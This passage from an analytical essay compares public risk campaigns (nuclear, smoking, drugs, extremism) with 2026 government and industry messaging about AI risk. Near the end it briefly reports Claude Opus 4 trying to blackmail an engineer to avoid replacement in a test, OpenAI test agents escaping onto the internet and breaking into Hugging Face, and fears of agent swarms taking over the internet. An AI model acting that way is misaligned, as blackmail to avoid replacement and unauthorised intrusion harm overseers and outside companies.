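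Eisenhower eventually got around the problem by changing the subject to peaceful uses of atomic energy. On 8 December 1953 he proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity. He kept a little of the candour in this speech, known as Atoms for Peace, disclosing that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions and that hydrogen weapons had the force of millions of tons of TNT. But he gave no stockpile numbers, and the government put its effort into promoting the peaceful uses. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Operations Coordinating Board Develops a Strategy to Promote Eisenhower’s Atoms for Peace* describes the strategy that officials had drafted by February 1954 for doing this at home and abroad. In March, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat,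 and the world learned about the danger from newspapers.

### The Day After

Thirty years later, the television network ABC broadcast the kind of picture that Eisenhower had found too gloomy. *The Day After*, shown on 20 November 1983, followed ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear war. About 100 million people watched it. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, describes how both sides of the argument over nuclear weapons prepared for the film to have an enormous effect. Supporters of a nuclear freeze, a halt to making, testing and deploying the weapons, organised viewing parties and vigils. Their opponents predicted hysteria. Members of an anti-nuclear doctors' group cleared their diaries for the next day to look after distraught viewers.

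The help lines received few calls. A poll by George Washington University found that support for the freeze had not changed, and according to *Time*, another poll found that more people backed President Reagan's nuclear policies after the film than before. The *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* filmed two politically active families. The family that favoured the freeze thought the film would alert people to the danger, while the one that opposed the freeze called the film propaganda.

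The 1983 television film *The Day After* had little room to win people over. As many as eight in ten Americans already supported a nuclear freeze in 1982, but about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to one, and scenes of a nuclear attack on Kansas could not settle that doubt. The film also left viewers to choose their own remedy, and the government quickly supplied one. Secretary of State George Shultz said on ABC straight after the broadcast that nuclear war was unacceptable and that this was why America needed its weapons.

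Polls about policy may have missed other effects of *The Day After*. Schofield and Pavelchak's *Fallout From The Day After* (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. It asked how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether they thought their own political actions could help to prevent it, and concluded that reports of the opinion polls had given the wrong impression. The film may have made people think more about nuclear war even though support for the freeze stayed the same. It also affected Reagan, who wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". But he still sent new missiles to Europe, and Overpeck finds no immediate change in his foreign policy.

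### Smoking: a campaign that probably worked

Campaigns against smoking offer much better evidence, because researchers can count smokers. In 1998 the big American tobacco companies settled lawsuits by 46 states, and some of the money created the American Legacy Foundation. In 2000 the foundation launched a national campaign for teenagers called "truth". (At least one proposal for public messaging about AI borrows the name.) In one advertisement, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent the people tobacco killed in America each day. The campaign gave teenagers somebody to rebel against by showing them that the industry had lied to sell a deadly product, and it seldom told them not to smoke.

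Teenage smoking then fell sharply, but it had already been falling. Cigarettes had become more expensive after the settlement, and several states were running their own campaigns. In a 2005 paper in the *American Journal of Public Health*, Matthew Farrelly and colleagues had to work out how much of the fall was due to the "truth" campaign.

The advertisements ran nationally, but teenagers in some areas saw many more of them because viewing habits and channels differ between local television markets. The researchers used this variation to test whether smoking fell faster where exposure was higher. They measured exposure in gross rating points, an advertising measure in which 100 points means one showing for the average member of the intended audience. They combined these figures with an annual survey of about 50,000 pupils in the 8th, 10th and 12th grades, from 1997 to 2002, and allowed for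 cigarette prices, state programmes and the pupils' backgrounds.

Youth smoking did fall faster. Between 1999 and 2002, the share of pupils who smoked dropped from 25.3% to 18.0%. The researchers used the relationship between exposure to the campaign and smoking to calculate what would have happened without it, and attributed about 22% of the drop to the campaign. That is roughly one and a half percentage points, or about 300,000 fewer young smokers.

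The amount of advertising in each place was not assigned at random, so places with more of it may also have been changing in ways the researchers did not measure. The foundation also helped to evaluate its own campaign, since its president co-wrote the paper. But evidence from a later campaign by a different sponsor supports the same conclusion. Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, followed 5,185 young people during a Food and Drug Administration campaign. Those with more exposure were less likely to start smoking, and the researchers estimated that the campaign had kept about 348,000 young Americans from starting between 2014 and 2016.

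Philip Morris ran a rival to the "truth" campaign called "Think. Don't Smoke". In *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) compared young people who remembered each campaign. Those who remembered "truth" held stronger views against smoking and were less likely to take it up. Those who remembered the Philip Morris advertisements became more inclined to smoke soon, but did not start more often. Comparing people by what they remember is a weaker test than comparing them by how much advertising they were exposed to, because teenagers already interested in cigarettes may notice advertisements about them. Still, Philip Morris had an obvious reason to prefer a weak warning, since it sold cigarettes.

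The benefits may not last. Florida began its own "truth" campaign in 1998, before the national one. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) found that youth smoking in the state was still falling in 2004, after the campaign had ended, but had risen significantly by 2006 among those aged 16 and over. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, which used national data from 2002 to 2017, found no evidence that teenagers who saw more anti-smoking advertisements in their last year of school were less likely to have started smoking by 19 or 20.

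### Drugs: a campaign that may have backfired

Between 1998 and 2004 Congress spent nearly a billion dollars on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which mainly aimed to keep teenagers away from marijuana. The White House drug policy office ran the campaign, which included the disguised news stories that GAO ruled illegal in 2005.

Robert Hornik and colleagues published the main evaluation in 2008, also in the *American Journal of Public Health*. The campaign ran everywhere and almost every teenager saw it, so they could not compare places with and without it. Instead, interviewers visited the same young people, aged 9 to 18, up to four times between 1999 and 2004. The first round included 8,117 people and the last 5,126. The researchers compared those who had seen many advertisements with similar young people who had seen fewer, and checked whether exposure in one round predicted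 attitudes and drug use in the next.

Most of the comparisons showed no effect, and the other results were the opposite of what the campaign intended. In one round, young people who had seen more advertisements went on to have weaker intentions to avoid marijuana and a weaker sense that others disapproved of it. Those who had seen more in the third round were also more likely to have started using marijuana by the fourth, though this result only just reached statistical significance. Together, these results are strong evidence that the campaign did no good and suggestive evidence that it did harm.

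Hornik and colleagues proposed two explanations. One is that teenagers resent being told what to do and may want to assert their freedom, which psychologists call reactance. The other is that every advertisement also unintentionally implies that marijuana use is common. If the government spends a billion dollars urging teenagers not to smoke marijuana, a teenager may reasonably conclude that many teenagers smoke it. The researchers found some support for this second explanation. Young people who had seen more advertisements tended to think that more of their peers used marijuana, and those who thought so were more likely to start.

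GAO examined the evaluation in 2006, judged it sound, and suggested that Congress limit the campaign's money until the drug office could show that the campaign worked. By then the office had replaced the old advertisements with a new series, "Above the Influence", which presented refusing drugs as independence. A 2011 study by Michael Slater and colleagues linked the new series with lower marijuana use. The topic and the sponsor were the same, so the wording probably mattered, though the study covered a different period and different teenagers than the evaluation did.

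### Counter-extremism: the trouble with hiding the speaker

In 2007 the British Home Office set up the Research, Information and Communications Unit (RICU) to weaken the appeal of terrorist propaganda. Young Muslims who distrusted the government were unlikely to take advice from it, so RICU paid a communications company to make films, websites and leaflets that community groups released as their own. *The Guardian* revealed the scale of this work in 2016. One project, "Help for Syria", appeared to be a campaign offering advice on raising money for refugees. Its staff talked to thousands of students at university fairs and sent leaflets to 760,000 homes, and the recipients did not know the government was behind it.

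The advice may have been good, and some of the groups sincerely agreed with what they published, but GAO had rejected that defence in the clean water case. After 2016, even a Muslim group that criticised extremism without government money had to expect questions about who was funding it.

The US State Department argued openly with supporters of Islamic State on Twitter. Its English-language campaign, "Think Again Turn Away", began in late 2013 and used an account that carried the department's name and seal. Rita Katz, who tracks extremists online, wrote in *Time* in 2014 that the account was embarrassing because it got into petty arguments with jihadists and gave them a bigger audience. Outside experts who reviewed the work in 2015 doubted whether the government should deliver such messages itself. The next year the department replaced the office responsible with one that relied more on foreign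 partners, which again raised the question of how much the partners' audiences should know. Neither government has published good evidence that its campaign kept anyone from joining a terrorist group.

Research on counter-narratives, messages that challenge the stories extremists use to justify violence, is only slightly more encouraging in general. Carthy, Doody and colleagues (2020) reviewed experiments on them in *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*. *Government‐Led Communication Campaigns for Reducing Violent Extremism*, the plan for a later review, reports that across the 19 studies they reviewed, counter-narratives had a small overall effect on risk factors. Seeing members of a distrusted group who did not fit the stereotype made people feel less threatened and less hostile, while direct persuasion tended to provoke resistance. Feeling less hostile does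 not necessarily stop someone from committing violence, and there was no clear fall in people's intention to act violently. *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme* cautions, however, that too few good studies have measured this intention for a firm conclusion.

### How AI compares

The campaigns differed in whether people agreed about the danger, whether the audience could do anything about it, who appeared to be speaking, and whether anyone measured the effect.

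| Campaign | Was the danger agreed? | Could the audience act? | Who was seen to speak? | Was the effect measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists, 1945–47 | Yes, but not the remedy | Only through politics | The people who built the bomb | No |
| Operation Candor, 1953 | Inside government, but not how much to disclose | Slightly, through civil defence | The president, under the plan | Never ran as planned |
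| *The Day After*, 1983 | Yes, but not the remedy | Only through politics | A television network | Polls and a before-and-after survey |
| "truth", from 2000 | Yes | Yes, by not smoking | A foundation opposed to the tobacco industry | Yes, by advertising dose |
| Anti-drug campaign, 1998–2004 | Disputed by many teenagers | Yes, by refusing drugs | The government, at times in disguise | Yes, by repeated interviews |
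| RICU and "Think Again Turn Away" | Not by the people it aimed to reach | Yes, by not joining | Community groups in Britain, the State Department in America | Hardly at all |

There is broad agreement about some AI risks. Almost nobody disputes that criminals use cloned voices to steal money, so a campaign about this fraud could resemble one about smoking. But experts disagree about the risk of extinction, and a campaigner who warns about it has to rely on forecasts, whereas the "truth" campaign against smoking had decades of death statistics to use by 2000. The atomic scientists had stronger evidence than forecasts, because Hiroshima had already happened, and they still could not get the public to draw the conclusion they wanted.

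When a scammer uses AI to imitate a relative, people can protect themselves by hanging up and calling the relative back. They can act against the risk of extinction only by pressing companies and governments, so the closest precedents are the nuclear campaigns. The one clear success among those campaigns made a narrow demand, to stop testing above ground. This gave frightened parents something specific to ask for, and inspectors could detect a violation from another continent. A general warning about superhuman machines doesn't specify a remedy, and some listeners may decide that their country should build them first.

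It is also unclear who should speak to the public about AI risk. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and the record of "Think. Don't Smoke" is a reason to be wary of industry-funded safety advertisements. Tobacco companies' money also funded "truth", but the companies did not control that campaign because the money came from a court settlement. RICU's experience is a reason to avoid running a campaign under a trusted group's name while hiding who is behind it.

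Researchers can measure whether a campaign helps people understand a risk better, rank it higher or fall for fewer scams, though no survey can show that it prevented extinction. A sponsor could go further than the "truth" campaign did by choosing at random which towns see the advertisements first and comparing them with the towns still waiting. It would need to ask what people concluded as well as what they remembered, since teenagers remembered the anti-drug advertisements well without drawing the intended conclusions.

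## Governments on AI risk: warnings, reassurance and counter-messaging

Governments have begun talking to the public about AI risk, but with different aims. In 2026 the British government started preparing households for emergencies that AI could make more likely, while hoping that more people would use AI. In the United States, the Trump administration spent the autumn telling people that warnings about AI risk were a hoax.

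### Britain's list of dangers

On 14 July 2026 the British government published a new edition of its National Risk Register, the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score the 95 risks it lists. They imagine the worst plausible version of each event, leaving out highly unlikely extremes, and rate its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They look two years ahead for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, and five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards. They give a pandemic caused by an unknown germ the top score for impact and a likelihood of 5% to 25%.

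UK officials class AI as a chronic risk, one that erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years, rather than scoring it in this way. They cover it in the government's separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, alongside climate change and an ageing population. The guide to the register otherwise mentions AI only as something that makes other dangers worse, by automating cyber attacks, speeding them up and letting less skilled people carry them out. The new entries in the register include cyber attacks on the water supply and on data infrastructure.

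The guide never mentions loss of control, the possibility that an advanced AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. But the government takes this possibility seriously enough to study it. In February an MP asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not answer yes or no, but said the science department has its own AI risk register that includes them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In March Kanishka Narayan, a science minister, told Parliament that many experts take loss of control seriously, in another answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces.

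Officials have a reasonable case for leaving loss of control of AI off their list of risks. Nobody knows how to estimate its likelihood over the next two years, and a made-up number would look more reliable than it was. Officials did estimate the likelihood of a disease that nobody has discovered yet, but they could draw on centuries of pandemics. Still, readers cannot tell whether officials consider loss of control too unlikely to list or too hard to score. One sentence explaining the reason would inform people without frightening them.

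Most people will never read the UK's National Risk Register. The government publishes it for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups, and directs everyone else to a website called Prepare (*National Risk Register 2026*, 2026).

### Three days of bottled water

When the register came out, the Cabinet Office also told Parliament that it would run a public awareness campaign later in the year (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2026). The campaign, "Be Ready", began on 22 October and asks households to keep enough supplies to last three days without water, power, phones or the internet. Outlook India's *Is Britain Preparing For A Major Crisis?* lists three litres of drinking water per person per day, food that doesn't need a fridge, torches, spare batteries, power banks and a radio. More than 500 charities, businesses and religious groups have agreed to pass on the advice.

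The government was nervous about its own message. According to The Straits Times' *UK makes quiet shift to prepare for supply chain shortages* (2026), Keir Starmer had planned the campaign for earlier in the year, but his successor as prime minister, Andy Burnham, delayed it because he thought it would make a gloomy start to his premiership. The government then released it on a website with a written statement to Parliament, and had scheduled no minister to speak about it. The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, mentioned it only because journalists asked him about resilience. He wanted people to be "alert but not alarmed". An official had already promised that the campaign would be nothing like "duck and cover", the American advice to schoolchildren about nuclear attack (Midlane, *Brits Told to Stockpile Water and Tinned Food*, 2026).

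The worry was more about panic buying than panic itself. Jim Bligh of the British Retail Consortium told MPs that people will rush out to buy a product if the government tells them to, and that he did not know whether shops would run out of water. Shoppers had emptied the shelves of toilet paper and pasta in March 2020. But a quiet campaign may go unnoticed. In research that the government cited, only 13% of people felt prepared for an emergency that cut off essential services, and 84% wanted more information. According to PoliticsHome's *Tories draw up plans for household emergency planning pamphlet*, Conservatives drew up a pamphlet for every home, and one of them feared that the government's campaign would "fall flat" without one.

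"Be Ready" gives people something to do, which the drafts for Operation Candor failed for not doing. Its advice also applies whatever the cause of an emergency. A family needs the same torch whether a storm or an AI-assisted hacker has cut off the electricity, so the government can prepare people for some effects of AI without settling any argument about AI.

The drawback is that people learn nothing about AI. The supplies do not help against a caller who has cloned a daughter's voice, and would be no use if people lost control of an advanced system.

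The timing gave people another reason to be suspicious. The campaign started the week before a budget in which the chancellor had to decide how much more to spend on defence, and the report in The Straits Times suggests ministers wanted voters to understand why the decision was hard. Operation Candor made a similar shift in 1953, from giving citizens the facts to winning their support. The advice to store water is sound either way, but people who suspect the campaign is about the budget may pay less attention to it.

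### Building trust to speed up adoption

British ministers rarely mention the dangers of AI without mentioning the benefits. In the announcement of the new register, Darren Jones, a senior minister, said that AI gives criminals new ways to attack and also offers "huge opportunities for our economy and security" (Defence Online, 2026). The Cabinet Office paired the two in nearly the same way in its statement to Parliament. The government is counting on AI for economic growth, so it needs the public to accept the technology.

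*What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), a report by the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, sets out how to win public acceptance of AI. It draws on an Ipsos survey of 3,727 British adults in May and June 2025. Thirty-nine percent saw AI as more of a risk to the economy, and 20% saw it as more of an opportunity. Nearly half had not used generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures, in the previous year. The most common obstacle to using it was a lack of trust in what it produces, which 38% mentioned.

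The institute's main finding is that people who use AI are less afraid of it. Among weekly users, 26% considered it a risk to society, against 56% of people who never use it, and a link between use and optimism remained after the researchers allowed for age and other personal characteristics. The institute describes a spiral in which trust and use reinforce each other. That may be right, but a single survey cannot show how much trust leads to use and how much use leads to trust. People who already like AI are more likely to try it, so a campaign that pushed reluctant people to use it might not change their minds. Using a chatbot also teaches people little about the most serious risks. Someone who gets good help with emails every week does not learn from this whether criminals can use the product to attack a water company.

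The institute argues that the government should build "justified trust", which people give to systems that have earned it. It does not recommend an advertising campaign, because it thinks marketing and persuasion will not be enough. It wants officials to test AI in public services and publish the results, fill gaps in the law, and train people who lack skills. It also proposes open days at organisations that use AI, and a national centre where visitors could try the technology and have a say in its development. It suggests that politicians talk about specific uses that people can picture, such as faster medical appointments. It lists knowledge of realistic risks as part of a healthy public attitude.

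This plan is much better than a publicity drive. But all of it is aimed at adoption, as the paper's subtitle makes clear, and that affects how the paper treats bad news. When tests show that a system does harm, the paper recommends improving it, though sometimes it would be right to switch it off. A government that follows the plan should be judged partly on whether it publishes results that would lead people to use AI less.

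One of the paper's examples shows that distrust can be reasonable, although it confuses two Dutch scandals. The paper says that SyRI, a government system for detecting benefit fraud, wrongly accused about 26,000 people before a court stopped it. A court did stop SyRI in 2020, but the 26,000 were parents whom the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused over childcare benefits, and who had good reason not to trust the system more.

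### Can a promoter also be neutral?

Britain's handling of BSE shows what can happen when one part of government both promotes an industry and warns the public about it. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the agriculture ministry was responsible for both farmers' interests and food safety. As BSE, a brain disease, spread through cattle, officials repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. In 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal disease from it. A public inquiry concluded in 2000 that officials had believed the risk was remote and had not lied, but that it was a mistake to reassure people for fear of an overreaction. By then the government had given responsibility for food safety to a separate agency.

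The British science department is in a similar position with AI. It promotes the technology, keeps the government's AI risk register and houses the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers. Even if its officials are entirely honest, they will have to decide how much to say about worrying but uncertain findings, and the department's main policy of promoting AI will give them a reason to say less each time.

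A government that promotes AI can still tell the truth about its risks, and it has facts that nobody else has, but it is not neutral. Moving the testers and the risk register out of the department that promotes AI would help, as a similar move did with food safety, because the people who find a danger could then announce it without asking the people whose plans it would upset.

### "The whole thing is a hoax"

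The American government took a more hostile line. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, warned that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Dario Amodei then called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him.

President Trump answered the warnings on Monday 14 September in a series of posts on Truth Social, the social network he owns a large stake in. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he called them part of a "sick conspiracy" and put them in the same category as climate change, his impeachments and the investigation into his links with Russia. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference and put him on speakerphone. Trump told the audience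 that "the robots will not be taking over", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026).

That week the administration also found an opponent to blame in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how money and time can do the most good. The movement began with causes such as malaria and farm animals, and some of its members and donors have since put a lot of effort into AI safety. Its reputation suffered badly when Sam Bankman-Fried, its best-known donor, went to prison for fraud. A Defense Department account on X posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Three days later, Gold (2026) reported on this effort for Semafor in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, illustrating the story with a post from the same account.

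The account's name, DoWCTO, refers to the chief technology officer of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Emil Michael, who holds that post, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, supplied much of the theory. He argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of well-funded organisations, including former Biden officials, was pushing for regulation. On their podcast, he and his co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a "psyop", a coordinated psychological operation, connected with the coming election and competition from open-source AI. Sacks was a private citizen by then. He had been the White House's AI "czar", but CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* notes that he had said in March that his time in the role was over.

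Readers can easily lose track of which of these messages came from the government. In late September, a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained the memo, reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author was a Trump political adviser who did not work there. But a story by the news agency AFP, published in Khaleej Times as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), called it a White House memo.

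| Message | Who was behind it | Was it official? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts calling AI fears a hoax, from 14 September | President Trump | Yes, though on a private network |
| The "psyop" claim | David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts | No |
| "Americanism, not effective altruism" | The account of the Defense Department's chief technology officer | Yes |
| Memo on effective altruism | A Trump political adviser outside the government | No, but staff passed it around the White House |
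| The Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | President Trump | Yes, a federal body |
| Orders to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" | President Trump and the State Department | Yes, for federal staff |

The official messages carried their senders' names, so GAO would be unlikely to call them covert propaganda.

### The administration's case

Trump makes a serious argument alongside the insults. He believes that the United States is ahead of China in AI and that slowing down would lose that lead. He also expects enormous economic gains. In a post on 19 September, he predicted that AI might come to make up as much as 25% of the American economy and said that towns with data centres already had higher salaries and lower taxes, according to Outlook India's *Trump Announces AI Force, Says He Will Soon Name An 'AI Czar'*. On misuse, he wrote that the government would be "looking for BAD"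 and could deal with it through the existing criminal and civil courts.

Sacks made a milder version of the case to CBS News. He thought that some caution was sensible, but that people had exaggerated the threat to humanity and that development should continue.

The administration also questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings. Trump asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. That is a fair question, and so is who pays for safety campaigns. The Stanford Review tries to trace that funding in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*.

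None of this shows that the danger is a hoax. The argument about China concerns the consequences of slowing down, so someone could accept all of it and still think that advanced AI might kill a great many people. The country would then face a terrible choice, which Trump avoided having to defend by calling the danger a hoax. The argument about the courts works for fraud, because a judge can punish the criminal and compensate the victim, but not for a disaster that leaves nobody to sue. Questioning the motives behind a warning doesn't show that the warning is false, even if a rich donor paid for it.

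### How the targets replied

Amodei told CBS News that "there are real dangers" and that the industry had lied to people about whether the technology had risks. He and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, have both said that they are not effective altruists, but they do have connections to the movement. Daniela Amodei's husband used to run a philanthropy that funded AI safety, and effective altruism had many supporters among Anthropic's early staff and funders. The memo used facts like these to place Dario Amodei among the movement's founders. It also listed ideas that conservative readers would dislike, including veganism and rights for digital minds, and accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families". The memo did not directly link those ideas to Amodei, according to Curi and Caputo, but a reader who saw them next to his name could make the connection.

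Effective altruists were slow to answer the administration's campaign, partly because they have no leader who can speak for them. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded to AFP that the movement's ideas are strange enough for people to sincerely misunderstand them, but he saw the attention as a chance to explain them. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other critics of the campaign said the administration was distracting from growing public concern about AI.

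Effective altruism was a clever target to attack. Most people have to judge warnings about AI by who gives them, and it is much easier to persuade a conservative voter that the speaker belongs to an odd Californian movement than that the speaker is wrong about machine learning. The obvious weakness of the attack is that people outside the movement were worried too, including Steve Bannon and members of both parties in Congress who had taken up AI safety.

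There is little sign that the campaign changed many minds quickly. The AP-NORC poll began ten days after Trump's first posts, and most Republicans still said that AI was developing too fast. The share of all adults who said this had barely changed since Pew's poll in February, though perhaps even more people would have worried if Trump had said nothing.

### Changing the name

In the autumn Trump asked his followers to choose a more flattering name for AI, with options that included "Superior Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence", according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). He settled on "super intelligence". RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that an executive order directed federal agencies to use the term in letters, reports, websites and policy documents as far as the law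 allows. A White House spokesperson said the government should use a name that reflects the technology's "full promise and opportunities". In October a State Department cable extended the change to staff emails, speeches and job titles, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

The new name, "superintelligence", causes a practical problem because researchers already use it for a machine that does not exist yet, one far more capable than people at almost everything, which they fear might escape human control. If federal staff must use the same word for a program that sorts email, they will have trouble explaining the difference clearly. Eisenhower created a similar difficulty when he kept the word "thermonuclear" out of official statements. The change may not even help the administration, because people who have heard that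 superintelligence could kill everyone may not be reassured when the government says it already uses it.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, in place of the "AI Force" he had promised two weeks earlier. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes its purpose, which is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force* adds that it will handle the federal government's dealings with consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and AI companies. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its four leaders are Emil Michael, whose office's account posted the slogan against effective altruism; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive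 companies; the director of national intelligence; and the head of the government's personnel office.

A consumer group worried about AI will therefore take its concerns to people whose job is to keep the industry ahead. Britain's science department has a milder form of the same problem. The British government wants growth from AI but still lets its officials treat the dangers as real, whereas an American official who did so in public would contradict the president.

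### Who else could teach the public?

From February 2025, the European Union's AI Act required companies that supply AI systems, or use them at work, to make sure their staff understood the technology and its risks well enough. The rule reached people only through their jobs, and it let companies decide how much to say about the dangers of their own products. Nine months later, the European Commission proposed dropping the duty and having governments encourage companies to train staff instead, because it thought the rule burdened small firms.

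Two lawyers who used to advise the leadership of the FTC want companies to pay for public education about AI without controlling it. Laroia and Slaiman (2026), in *Why We Need a 'Truth Campaign' for the AI Era*, point out that most of what the public hears about AI comes from companies with billions to spend on marketing and little reason to encourage scepticism. They propose a rival campaign, modelled on the "truth" advertisements against smoking. It would warn people about cloned voices and faked pictures, and teach them that chatbots make things up and that companies may use private conversations to train future models. The money could also fund school lessons, training for workers whose employers use AI to watch them, and independent groups that test AI models.

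Laroia and Slaiman want states that win lawsuits against technology companies to compensate victims first, then put part of what remains into a "Digital Resilience Fund". When the FTC won $5 billion from Facebook in 2019, the law did not let it spend any of that on educating consumers. State attorneys general have more freedom, and many are suing technology companies. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading parents about the safety of its products, and 41 attorneys general have joined a group of federal cases about the design of social media.

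This arrangement deals with the conflict of interest better than anything the British or American government has tried, because neither the companies nor the president would write the advertisements. It still depends on politicians, since most state attorneys general are elected and a new one could choose a different message. But the fifty states would be unlikely to all change their messages in the same way at once.

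The anti-smoking campaign had an easier job because it only had to turn people against a product. Few people want a campaign against all use of AI, so an AI campaign would have to teach people when to trust the technology, which is harder to convey briefly and harder to measure. Laroia and Slaiman credit the anti-smoking campaign and new laws with permanently changing American behaviour, but studies of the campaign don't support so strong a claim.

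Paying for the campaign with lawsuit settlements would also limit what it could talk about. Laroia and Slaiman explain that a settlement usually has to address the harm in the lawsuit, so a case about a chatbot that endangered children could pay for lessons in schools. No court has heard a case about human extinction, and no one would survive to bring one. State legislatures could add money for broader purposes, but without it the fund would cover only the harms that people already know about.

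Even the proposed lessons could mislead people about larger risks. Laroia and Slaiman want the public to know that chatbots are "predictive text machines". That is a useful correction for people who treat a chatbot as an oracle or a friend. But AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems by the time of Amodei's September warning, and someone who had learned to think of AI as a fancier phone autocomplete would have found that very hard to understand.

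## What AI developers tell the public, and why they are doubted

AI developers know their models best, but they also sell them and decide which failed tests to disclose. This makes it hard to tell how much an executive's public warning or reassurance is based on what the company has seen and how much on what it stands to gain.

Even developers don't fully know what their models can do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admitted the next month that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in a cyber attack, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI призналась* (2026).

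### What the executives say

Executives explain themselves at greatest length in essays. Griffin and Wagner, in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, treat these essays as a genre in which each company defines its place in the industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published at least three in 2026. He shared the first, a 38-page essay, with Axios before publication, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning to the world.

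Amodei's essays became more urgent over the year. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued against "doomerism", thought the odds of overcoming the risks were good, and asked for limited rules until there was evidence for stronger ones. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. On 12 September he wrote that companies must slow down. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet".

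Three rivals backed him within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful, writing that the details "need working through, but the direction is correct". Hassabis is the company's best-known voice on risk, but he no longer decides from day to day what it builds. He had become its chair in August, and Koray Kavukcuoglu had taken over its daily work, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

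Mark Zuckerberg of Meta took the opposite position. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August, he expressed surprise that AI developers' talk was "so filled with doom" and could not understand why anyone who believed it would "rush to build that future". In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he worried more about a few institutions controlling AI than about any of the specific risks others discuss. After the September statements, he said safety was up to each company, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

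Zuckerberg's question is a good one. Amodei answers that if careful companies stopped, authoritarian governments would build the technology anyway, so the responsible course is to build it more slowly. This argument is coherent, but every developer can make it, and it always concludes that the developer should keep building.

### Launches, system cards and advertisements

In an essay, an executive states what he believes, or what he wants readers to think he believes, and readers can check little of it. A system card is more useful. Developers publish one with a new model to describe how they tested it and what went wrong. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that the model often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. The researchers had made up the engineer and his office and had deliberately left the model few other options, but many people who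 saw the headlines never learned that.

The developer still chooses the tests, writes the model card and decides when to publish it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In late July 2026, according to iXBT, OpenAI broke up the team that judged whether its models could cause a catastrophe, spread the work among other departments and did not disclose who signs off on the final judgment.

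When AI developers launch a product, they can make its danger part of the announcement. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Lusthaus (2026), who studies cybercrime, observed that the restriction added to the model's mystique. Finance ministers and central bankers said they were worried, while some experts called the whole thing a "nothingburger".

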